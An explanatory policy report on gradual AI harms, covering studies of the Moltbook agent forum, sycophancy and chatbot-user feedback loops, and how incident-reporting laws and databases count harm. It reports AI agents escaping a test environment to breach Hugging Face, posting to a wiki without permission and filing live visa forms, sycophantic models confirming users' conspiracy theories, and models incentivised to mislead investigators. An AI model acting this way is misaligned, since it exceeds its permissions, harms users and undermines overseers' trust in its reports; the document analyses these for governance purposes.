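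Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15% were autonomous by this test, 55% were human-influenced and 30% were in between. The study also traced six episodes that had made world news, including a lobster-themed religion and the manifestos against humans, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. A 44-hour shutdown gave the method some support. Afterwards, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and 88% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, well above the usual share of such accounts.

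Irregular timing may also come from scripts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active accounts still running at the end of their study were irregular. Their typical gap between actions was under four minutes, and often under one, which suggests scripts that fire in bursts. The two studies measured timing differently, since Ning Li left out comments, but the later finding that heavy users were almost all irregular still weakens the 55% figure. That figure is more safely read as the share of accounts that were not following the standard schedule, whether because of a person or a script.

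Under both readings, a small number of operators have a great deal of influence. Ning Li found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments, with timing coordinated to within a second, until Moltbook intervened and their share fell to 0.5%. Tran worries that someone who controls many accounts can make a view look like a consensus among independent agents, then deny owning the accounts. If other agents rely on the forum to learn what is generally believed, the false consensus could end up in the advice they give their owners. This is a plausible way for harm to surface slowly, but the Moltbook studies did not examine what agents told their owners.

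### A forum with little social life

Zerhoudi and colleagues looked for signs of lasting relationships and found few. In 86% of the threads that had comments, no comment ever received a reply, and 91% of authors never commented in their own threads. The first comment typically arrived within a minute and shared almost no vocabulary with the post. When one account responded to another, the second responded back only 3.3% of the time, compared with 22–60% on human platforms. Of the agents that had acted at least five times, 93% had become inactive before the end of the 40 days.

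The agents' checklist did change their behaviour. When Moltbook capped the activity of new accounts in February, they took 88% fewer actions on their first day. Around the start of March, the checklist gained an instruction not to post merely because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. General encouragement to upvote good posts had little effect. These are simple before-and-after comparisons, so other changes may have contributed, and the March comparison uses only four days of data from after the revision. Still, effects this large suggest that the forum's operator influenced the agents' behaviour far more than the agents influenced one another.

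Moltbook is therefore weak evidence about what societies of AI agents would do by themselves, because these studies covered a period of weeks, its population kept disappearing, and nobody could reliably tell agents from people. It is better evidence about what goes wrong when an operator does not verify identities or enforce its own limits. *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) quotes George Chalhoub, a researcher at University College London, who called the spectacle "mostly performative" but thought it a useful warning about agents that handle company systems or payments. Agents with longer memories and lasting goals might form the relationships that were missing on Moltbook.

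### How a chatbot and its user shape each other

When people talk with AI over months, harm could build up through a loop. Li and colleagues break this loop into steps adapted from research on social media feeds. Suppose a man tells a companion app that his brother forgot his birthday.

1. The service observes. It has his words, his corrections and the times at which he comes back, and it can ask questions to learn more.
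2. It infers something about him, perhaps that he feels neglected by his family.
3. It adapts. The next reply takes the neglect as given and tells him that he deserves better.
4. The man responds. He feels understood, so the next evening he brings another story about his brother, and he picks one that fits.

The service now has more evidence for its inference, although its own reply helped produce that evidence. After a few months the man may find it hard to think of his brother in any other way. The service can adapt like this without the developer retraining the model, either within one conversation or through notes it saves between sessions.

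Social media feeds have a similar loop. Li and colleagues cite research by Brady and colleagues in which people who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage expressed more of it later. But a feed mostly chooses among existing posts, while a chatbot can write a new answer to the doubt its user has just raised. A chatbot's saved memories can also carry a mistaken assumption from one month to the next. And because people use the same assistant for work, shopping and family trouble, an inference from one part of life can affect advice about another.

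Li and colleagues present this tighter loop as a hypothesis, and each step can also help the user. The service might remember that he prefers blunt advice, or ask whether his brother has been ill. A friend might tell him that he is being unfair. The loop becomes harmful only if it keeps strengthening a false or damaging belief and nothing interrupts it.

One reason to expect harm is *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI models to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Training can cause it, because developers often reward an assistant for answers that score well on a *preference model*, which predicts which answers people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential to distort a user's beliefs or choices.

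This creates a second, slower loop. Users approve of replies that agree with them, their approval can influence training, and the next model goes to everyone, including people who never rated a reply. However, Sharma and colleagues caution that users may sometimes have a genuine and lasting wish to defer to an assistant, in which case high ratings are not simply a mistake.

### What studies of users have found

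*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest randomised trial in this area, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

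The first version of the report, from March 2025, described several differences between the groups, but the updated version that Li and colleagues cite found no significant ones. Heavier use was still linked to worse outcomes, though the direction of causation is unknown.

The null result covers a narrow range of use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers had asked for, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. More than 70% had never used a companion chatbot. The trial is therefore some evidence that the choice between text and voice matters little for ordinary users over a month, but it is much weaker evidence about someone who spends three hours every night with a companion app.

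The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not measure the effect of using one versus not using one. In the March 2025 version, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly on average over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

Li and colleagues describe a later three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) in which repeated conversations with a sycophantic AI affected where people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real-world social interactions. According to the study's title, human interaction came to feel "more effortful and less satisfying". The experiment comes closer to testing the feared mechanism than the MIT and OpenAI trial did, because it studied the style of response itself. Three weeks is still short, and the result is limited to the response styles and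 people in the experiment.

Real conversations show problems that a trial with light use would miss. About one in 300 of the Claude.ai conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed had signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance because of a personal crisis. Some users treated the assistant as an authority over their lives, called it "Master" and asked permission for basic decisions. There was also some evidence of actual harm. Some people had adopted conspiracy theories that the assistant had confirmed, and then acted on them. Others had sent messages that it had drafted and later regretted sending them, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

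Sharma and colleagues also tracked change over time, using conversations on which users submitted feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, especially after May 2025. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the rise could also reflect a change in who submits feedback, or users trusting AI with more personal matters. The feedback data alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

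### Relief that may or may not last

Companion apps also help people, and there is reasonably direct evidence that they provide short-term relief. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by De Freitas and colleagues in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, which took measurements across a week and found that people felt less lonely after using an AI companion. Fang and colleagues mention earlier work that found similar benefits and a possible role for chatbots in preventing suicide. They also cite research in which people who saw chatbots as more human-like often reported better social health and less loneliness. An hour of relief is a real benefit to a lonely person, even if the effect is gone a month later.

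A person's loneliness can rise or fall over several weeks even if every chat brings relief. Suppose a woman rates her loneliness at 6 out of 10 before her evening chat and 4 after it. If chats gradually replace calls to friends, her rating before each chat might rise by half a point a week. After four weeks, she would start the evening at 8 and finish at 6. Comparing her ratings before and after each chat would show a two-point benefit every night, but comparing the first evening with the last would show that she had become lonelier. Her starting level could just as easily fall if the chats gave her the confidence to call a friend.

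The evidence of benefit and the evidence of harm are therefore compatible, because they come from different time spans and often from different people. For the outcomes these studies measured, the evidence for short-term relief is stronger than the evidence for any lasting effect, good or bad. A regulator that discouraged all heavy use would take away relief that some people demonstrably get, to prevent a harm of unknown size.

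### Harmed minorities and shrinking variety

Averages make the long-run question harder to answer because they can hide severe harm to a few people. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 300 were severely vulnerable, the same share as in the Claude.ai conversations, though conversations and people are different units. A trial of 981 people would then include about three of them. If all three went from the lowest to the highest score on the four-point loneliness scale used in the MIT and OpenAI trial, the average across all participants would rise by 0.009 points. Loneliness varied so much from person to person that the average at the start had a standard error of about 0.025, so a rise that small would be hard to detect.

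Sorting users by hours of use would not necessarily identify those who are harmed. Fang and colleagues cite studies of video games in which the most involved players did better than lonely people who played casually. A heavy user of a companion app may enjoy it alongside a full social life, while someone who consults it only before important decisions could count as a light user. The harmed group might have to be defined by what people use the service for, or by how they were doing before they started.

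An average can also stay the same while variety shrinks. If people's views on some question range from 1 to 9 and later range only from 4 to 6, the average may be 5 both times, but a society with a narrower range of views may be worse at noticing its mistakes. Among the agents on Moltbook, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.5% of communities contained every topic in roughly equal proportions, whatever the community was supposed to be about. Vocabulary was also uniform across communities and stayed so when Moltbook changed its instructions, so they attribute the uniformity to the underlying models. Ning Li cites an earlier analysis in which about a third of messages duplicated a few popular templates.

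Those figures describe text that agents wrote for one another. To find out whether people who consult the same few models come to write or think alike, researchers would have to compare people's own writing and opinions before and after they began using the models, and include a comparison group of people who did not use them. It is also uncertain whether assistants would help by offering users opposing views, because Li and colleagues point to a study of social media in which exposure to such views could increase political polarisation.

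## What incident-reporting rules catch and what they miss

Governments often learn of an AI failure only when somebody tells them, so several now require developers to report incidents. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body. Developers must report only events that meet the rules' definitions, which fit sudden disasters far better than gradual harms such as a rise in petrol margins or a slow loss of friends.

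### How a reporting rule works

A reporting rule settles who must report, what triggers a report, when it is due, who receives it and what happens next. New York's law is a useful example because its text is so specific. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers *frontier developers*, companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In the bill text from the New York State Senate, they must report a *critical safety incident*, which means any of the following:

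- Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

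Under the law, a *catastrophic risk* must involve a model contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in "a single incident". In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

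The developer must report such an incident within 72 hours of knowing, or having good reason to believe, that it has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The report goes to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services and gives the date, a short description and why the incident qualifies. The office reviews it and may pass it to other agencies. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations. The public sees only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2028.

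California's SB 53 has almost the same design. According to CounselStack's copy of the law, developers have 15 days from discovery to report an incident, with the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that it has the same 72-hour window as New York's law and that all three states use essentially the same definition.

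The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 55 applies to the most powerful general-purpose models, and Article 73 applies to *high-risk systems*, such as software that screens job applicants. Both depend on the Act's definition of a *serious incident*, which is wider than the American one. The EU definition includes any incident that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

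| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU AI Office | Serious incident | Without undue delay | In force; the Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national market-surveillance authorities | Serious incident | In the 2024 text, 15 days at most, 10 after a death and 2 for disrupted infrastructure | The EU has postponed its high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 |
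| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, to the state | Essentially the same as in California and New York | 72 hours | Takes effect at the beginning of 2027 |

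### A dramatic breach that fits badly

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The breach had a clear date, victim and developer, so it should have been an easy case for a reporting law.

California officials said the incident fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. It caused no deaths or injuries, and the damage was far below the catastrophic level, so under the state's definition it could qualify only as deception of the developer. Lawyers could dispute whether escaping from a test environment counts as deception, and whether it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

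Fischer and Presta think no breakout so far has clearly met the definition of a reportable incident. California's first annual summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and it may be very short. A short summary would reflect the narrow definition more than how often AI systems had gone wrong.

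In Europe, OpenAI and Anthropic both described their incidents to the Commission before the public learned of them, according to a Commission official quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office found OpenAI's account insufficient and opened an investigation. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, confirmed an investigation into both companies.

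The word "investigation" may overstate what has happened. In October, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the Commission had requested information, which is a preliminary step, but had not found a violation or imposed a sanction. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

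OpenAI may not have had to report the breach. On a narrow reading of the Act's definition, the breach caused none of the listed harms. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that this guidance is not binding. Some lawyers also argue that the Act does not apply to models still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that it does apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Punto Informatico expects this broad interpretation to cause legal disputes.

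### A slower case on a German wiki

Another case involving OpenAI's agents developed over weeks. Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a collaborative website for German software developers, to save results, exchange links and answers, and leave hints for agents that arrived later. Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026) reports that four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, an average of fewer than five each. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* reports about 18,000 messages and says the agents had permission to read the site but not to post on it.

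A reviewer looking at one agent's few edits might have seen a minor breach of the site's rules. The wiki's public page history let the researchers show a shared practice that outlasted individual agents. OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report, but a Commission spokesperson did not say when it arrived, so it is unclear whether the company sent it before or after outsiders noticed.

The case suggests that a reporting system can record a gradual pattern once somebody has collected the pieces and described them as one incident. This pattern was easier to piece together than most slow harms because the agents belonged to one developer, used one website and were active for less than two months.

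### What happens to a gradual harm

These rules would not cover the German petrol stations whose margins rose after they adopted pricing software, because ordinary pricing programs are not frontier models and petrol pricing is not among the AI Act's high-risk uses. If the stations used a frontier model, its developer would be covered, but thousands of small overcharges would still not be a single incident, and the 72-hour deadline would have no obvious start date.

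A companion chatbot built on a powerful model is a closer case, because the model's developer may already have a duty to report. Suppose 10,000 regular users gradually stop seeing their friends and one of them eventually dies by suicide. Under the EU definition, the death could be a serious incident if the chatbot contributed to it, even indirectly. The developer would have to learn of the death and establish a plausible connection. Its report would describe one death, though the same pattern of use might have affected the other 9,999 users.

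In the US states, even that death would probably not qualify. It did not involve stolen model weights, and a chatbot that encourages dependence while working as designed is not clearly out of control. The catastrophic-risk threshold applies to victims of a single incident, so sixty such deaths in a year would not meet it, even though the total exceeds the number in the definition.

### Ten incidents and four design faults

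*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, sets out eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applies them to ten cases.

The criteria work like a flowchart. An assessor first asks whether AI was a cause and whether the case falls within scope. Some events, such as a model helping with a biological weapon, lead straight to escalation. For the rest, the assessor looks for earlier incidents with the same root cause and, if there are any, judges the whole group together. The assessor then scores the type and severity of harm on a five-level scale, considers whether the harm has crossed borders or become irreversible, and finally checks for near misses. Each case ends as "escalate", "alert" or "discard".

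Five cases qualified for escalation and two for an alert, while three were discarded. The criteria worked well for a state-sponsored hacking campaign, where investigators could follow a specific chain of events. They worked less well for sexualised deepfakes made with xAI's chatbot Grok. At the peak, users produced about 6,700 of these images an hour without the consent of the people shown. One image might score 2 or 3 for severity, below the 4 needed for escalation. The deepfakes qualified only because the criteria let assessors judge them together.

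In discussing psychological harm from chatbots, Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for conditions such as psychosis or mania. These signs do not show that the chatbot caused the users' distress. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that, for a single conversation, nobody can answer the usual causal question of whether the harm would have occurred without the AI.

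They compared their criteria with the EU and Californian rules and identified four design faults.

Most of the triggers in both laws require harm to have happened, so a developer that sees only a dangerous conversation may have nothing to report. The developer may see a model give dangerous advice but never learn what the user did with it, while hospitals or police may see the injury without knowing about the conversation. The World Health Organization's rules avoid this problem for a few diseases, such as smallpox, where a single case requires notification.

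SB 53 refers to a single incident and has no provision for adding incidents together. By contrast, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to combine related computer failures that have the same root cause.

Some reporting thresholds are hard to test. To report a breach of fundamental-rights law, a developer needs to know which laws apply, what would breach them and what a breach would look like in its data. The American thresholds are easier to measure but so high that they miss many harms. A cyberattack that caused documented psychological harm to some of 10,000 users could fall below both the casualty and damage thresholds. DORA's thresholds are lower and include 100,000 affected clients, a disruption lasting more than 24 hours or losses above €100,000.

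*Applying event rules to standing conditions.* If chatbots are continuously harming some of their users in many countries, a test for cross-border harm is met every day. Officials would learn nothing new if the problem were escalated constantly, but they could miss it if it were never escalated. Gomez and colleagues propose watching for an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm, measured against a tolerance set in advance. This fault matters most for slow-surfacing harm, because an office that fixed the other three would still be waiting for an event.

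The stress test is only modest evidence. Gomez and colleagues applied their own criteria to ten cases they chose, and they accept that other assessors might have reached different conclusions. They did not observe an agency handling real reports. The criteria also had no rule for combining categories, which mattered for the two cumulative cases. Both scored 3 in several categories and 4 in none when measured against numerical descriptions of severity. Gomez and colleagues recorded both as "escalate" because they judged the aggregate harm to be severe, but another team could reasonably dispute that. The evidence for the faults themselves is stronger, because anyone can check them against the laws.

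### Public databases also count events

Public incident databases don't depend on legal duties to report, so they can include cases that no regulator has heard about. The volunteer-edited AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms as well as proven ones, but it is still organized around events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did.

The incident database can split a pattern across separately numbered entries. Gomez and colleagues treated an influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence as one case, but they had to assemble it from four entries. The incident database also has an entry for Moltbook's exposed database, a clear near miss. A few operators may also have been shaping what other agents treated as common opinion, but there was no comparable moment to record.

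An editor can enter a gradual harm if a publication gives it a date. The psychological-harm case in the stress test has its own entry, even though Gomez and colleagues describe it as a pattern across several providers with no trigger event. A similar pattern would be harder to enter if the company had published no figures.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, defines an incident more broadly, as an "event, circumstance or series of events" that leads to harm, which can include a standing condition. However, the OECD's public monitor collects its cases from news reports, and journalists are more likely to cover a lawsuit or a hacked company than loneliness that worsens slightly each month. The OECD has also found that laws and databases differ on whether near misses count and whether harm must have occurred, so counts from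 different sources cannot be compared directly.

### The US federal practices of October 2026

No US federal law clearly requires developers to report breakouts, but in October 2026 the government began to set up a process for reporting them. Anthropic had disclosed that a model under test filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that after this disclosure the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, said developers must disclose incidents immediately. It then assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design the process.

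On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. The agencies define a *control incident* as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight their operator has imposed. A *control near miss* is an event that stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies ask companies to share information about both and, where appropriate, to tell the public as early as feasible.

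For breakouts, this clearly improves on the state laws. Hoefer notes that a control incident counts even if nobody outside the company is affected, so the visa applications appear to qualify without any confirmed harm. The Hugging Face breach also appears to qualify. The definition covers "one or more" agents, so it could include group behaviour.

The word "uninstructed" excludes much of the slow harm described so far. A pricing agent told to maximise profit is following its instructions when it learns not to undercut a rival. A companion app that flatters its users may be doing what its owner intended. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies also treat an action caused by a malicious prompt as instructed. A message that spread between agents by telling them to copy it, as one did briefly on Moltbook, would therefore not count as a control incident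 on that ground alone.

Later guidance may cover more kinds of harm. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a separate part of its general incident guidance for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. That part is the more promising place to address effects on users, because a technically secure system can still do harm through bad outputs or decisions.

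### Near misses and candid reports

GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, better ways to trace actions to particular agents, and rules on what data developers must keep. Developers would have to plan how to fix the failures and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

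Near-miss reports could be useful because close calls happen more often than disasters and can expose the same weaknesses. A single report of a model submitting a real form by mistake could be an oddity, but thirty similar reports from five companies would suggest a common fault in test environments. Repeated reports of interactions between agents from different developers could also help identify harms that emerge slowly. But near-miss reports describe specific events, and gradual isolation or steadily rising prices may not involve any.

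A company may also hesitate to describe its failures honestly. Hoefer points out that a candid report can show what engineers knew and when, which could help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Reports filed under New York's law are exempt from the state's public-records law, but the office that receives them must consider sending them to the attorney general, who can sue the developer for violating the law.

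US aviation separates these roles more carefully. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff can report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. NASA removes identifying details before it shares what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration, which enforces the rules, generally does not penalise an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

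GovAI proposes piloting *safe harbours* for AI, which would reduce the legal risk of reporting early and honestly. These need limits, because a company could otherwise report a known danger mainly to protect itself and then leave it unfixed. One possible limit is to protect only the report, so that a prosecutor could still bring a case over the underlying conduct using evidence from elsewhere. A safe harbour would also do little to reveal harms that the company has not noticed.

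Aviation is also an imperfect model because a pilot usually knows when two aircraft have come too close, and thousands of people can report separately. With AI, one company often holds the relevant records, and the person affected may be a satisfied customer who sees nothing to report. Even after 50 years of building trust, aviation's voluntary reports cannot show how common a problem is, for reasons that also apply to AI reports.

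### Reports about cumulative harm

Changing the definition would address harm that surfaces slowly more directly. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the Commission's draft guidelines for Article 73 for assuming that one system causes one incident on one occasion. They want the guidelines to cover cumulative, systemic and non-physical harms, including those that arise when several systems interact. Their examples include the German petrol stations and a cyberattack in which the attackers split the work they gave an AI model into tasks that each looked innocent.

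A broader definition would not settle who must report. Two shops' pricing agents could keep prices high together without either one malfunctioning, and each vendor might see only its own agent. Requiring both vendors to report would achieve little unless they could recognise the pattern. A competition authority with prices from the whole market would be better placed to find it.

Gomez and colleagues group incidents that occur within a set period and share a technical fault, a model capability or a context. Once incidents exist, this method could help an office link reports from several companies, even if none of the companies knew about the others. The reports would need common categories and enough detail to identify the cause. Combining developers' data would also miss some cases. It would not have revealed the Russian influence campaign in Gomez and colleagues' collection, which intelligence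 agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered.

### Reports from users and outside researchers

Outsiders have already found problems that the formal reporting system missed or received late. GovAI notes that the public learned about the recent breakouts through independent research, government testers and the companies' own disclosures. Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticised the draft EU guidelines for giving users, academics and civil society no organised way to report.

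The EU has since opened separate reporting channels for different groups. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a complaints tool for the general public. The tool requires users to identify themselves and excludes complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers, so a companion-app user who suspects a breach of those duties cannot report it there. Employees and contractors with inside knowledge can use an anonymous whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on another firm's model have their own complaints route.

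California and New York allow any member of the public to report a critical safety incident. Both laws require the receiving office to review developers' reports but only allow it to review reports from the public. The form is also difficult for a user to complete, because the user must explain why the incident meets a definition based on mass casualties, stolen model weights and deception of the developer.

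In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) propose reforms for New York on behalf of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab. They want reporting to extend across the supply chain, to include companies that adapt or deploy a model as well as its original developer. This matters most for *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run, because the developer may never see how people use them. They cite a University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

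They also object to the law's computing threshold. The amount of computing used to train a model is a poor guide to what an agent may do with a bank account, so they would consider the agent's autonomy, its tools and the setting where it works. They add that models trained by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards successful behaviour, have an incentive to mislead the people who test them or investigate incidents. An investigator therefore needs evidence other than the model's explanation of what it did.

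Accepting reports from more sources would probably increase the number of unreliable ones. A user may blame a chatbot for a bad decision that had other causes, and a competitor may file a complaint to cause trouble. Matias and Zhang recommend standards for documenting and reducing conflicts of interest, along with infrastructure that makes reporting easier. Easier reporting would allow more reports from people with little time or legal help, but it would also increase the number of weak reports.

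### Too many reports

Any expansion of reporting can also overload the people who read the reports. Suppose a law required a separate report for every conversation with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs or actions. At the rate in the Claude.ai study, a service with 100 million conversations could have to file as many as 100,000 reports. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about ten people working full time for a year. Most would describe potential harm rather than an actual injury.

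A low reporting threshold could leave officials no better informed than a high one, because the important reports would be hard to find among the others. Companies might add to the problem by reporting trivial events to avoid a penalty. Staff may stop filling in the forms carefully if the events they report never lead to any action, which is known as reporting fatigue. Officials may become less careful too.

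For a standing condition, regular summaries may work better than a separate report for each case. New York's law already requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, normally every three months, whether or not an incident has occurred. Developers could use a similar summary to report how many users they examined, how many showed signs of severe dependence, and any change since the previous quarter.

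That would replace 100,000 forms with four summaries a year, but the figures would be useful only if companies measured the same thing, which they currently don't. Gomez and colleagues point out that OpenAI's indicators of psychosis and mania overlap with Anthropic's "disempowerment potential" but describe different problems. A user who asks a chatbot to make every decision might raise Anthropic's figure without appearing in OpenAI's. Companies would also need rules against quietly changing their methods, since a new detection program could make a stable problem appear to double or disappear from one quarter to the next.

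## How to turn incomplete reports into rates and trends

The number of reports about a harm is the product of three quantities:

reports = exposure × harm per exposure × reporting propensity

The number of reports depends on exposure, harm per exposure, and reporting propensity. Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, such as conversations. Harm per exposure is the share of those opportunities that end in harm. Reporting propensity is the chance that someone notices a harm and reports it. A count of reports alone cannot show which of the three has changed.

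Suppose complaints about a companion app double in a year in which conversations triple. Complaints per conversation have fallen by a third, but the change in harm per conversation depends on how likely people were to report harm. If that likelihood stayed the same, harm per conversation also fell by a third. If it halved because the company buried its complaints form in a menu, harm per conversation rose by a third, since 3 × 4/3 × 1/2 = 2. If it doubled because of a television documentary, harm per conversation fell by two-thirds.

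Incident databases and reporting laws are forms of *passive surveillance*, monitoring that relies on others to send in reports. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025) that voluntary systems may miss many events even where the law protects people who report. A legal duty to report can make events more likely to be reported, but the count then jumps when the duty takes effect. Anyone who compares the years before and after may mistake that jump for an increase in harm.

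### Choosing what to divide by

In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) considers missing exposure data the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. Regulators can largely avoid this problem with self-driving cars by comparing crashes with miles driven. Nearly every large American employer uses software to manage job applications, but regulators lack comparable data for hiring because employers don't have to disclose how many decisions about candidates AI influences.

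Even with complete data, someone has to choose what to divide the number of harms by. Suppose that in one month, 12 patients at a hospital are harmed after AI-assisted care. The hospital's AI tools produce a million outputs that month, most of which no clinician sees. Clinicians respond to 20,000 AI recommendations, and 5,000 patient visits involve AI. The harm rate is 12 per million outputs, 0.6 per thousand recommendations or 2.4 per thousand visits. If the supplier then doubles the number of background alerts, the rate per output falls by up to half, even though patients are no safer.

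Santoro points out that each of the three denominators implies a different view of who is responsible. Recommendations come closest to the moment when AI affects care, but most electronic health records don't log them. He also wants separate rates by race, gender and insurance status, because an overall rate can improve while one group does worse.

Choosing a denominator is harder for agent networks. If harm comes from interaction, the natural unit may be the pair of agents. A market with 100 agents that can all affect one another has 4,950 pairs, and one with 200 has 19,900. If each pair is still as likely to cause harm, doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the harm. A regulator that divided by the number of agents would conclude that each agent had become twice as dangerous.

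### Asking a question that data can answer

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for estimating trends from whatever public data exists. It starts with a *monitoring question*, which has four parts: the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe. For a companion app, the question might be how many adults who live alone (subject) and use the app daily (opportunity) stop seeing friends altogether (risk event) per year (timeframe).

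An analyst using this format has to state choices that a bare count would hide. The format also shows why gradual harm is hard to count. This question covers only people who have stopped seeing friends altogether, so it would leave out someone who went from seeing friends ten times a month to once. A looser definition would also include people who had merely been busy.

The analyst then estimates total harm and exposure in two periods. Mengesha and colleagues sort the evidence for each estimate into four tiers:

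1. Direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as official crash records.
2. An estimate that combines several partial sources. For harm, incident databases can provide a minimum.
3. A plausible range from experts, when no public figures support even a rough estimate.
4. Abstention, when the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

The whole result is only as certain as its weakest estimate. Declining to give an estimate is also a finding, because a government can learn from it which data is missing.

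Analysts can estimate the relative change in a harm between two periods without knowing what share of cases is reported, as long as that share stays the same. Suppose a database records 50 cases one year and 100 the next. If it includes 5% of cases in both years, the true numbers are 1,000 and 2,000. If it includes 10% in both, they are 500 and 1,000. Harm has doubled either way. But if the share rose from 5% to 10% between the two years, there were 1,000 cases in each year and harm did not change. Assuming a stable share is risky for a harm that has just made the news.

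### Sorting trends into categories

The framework divides growth in harm by growth in exposure to find the trend in harm per exposure, then assigns one of five categories.

| Category | Harm per exposure | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising |
| Mitigating | Falling | Rising |
| Concentrating | Rising | Falling |
| Receding | Falling | Falling |
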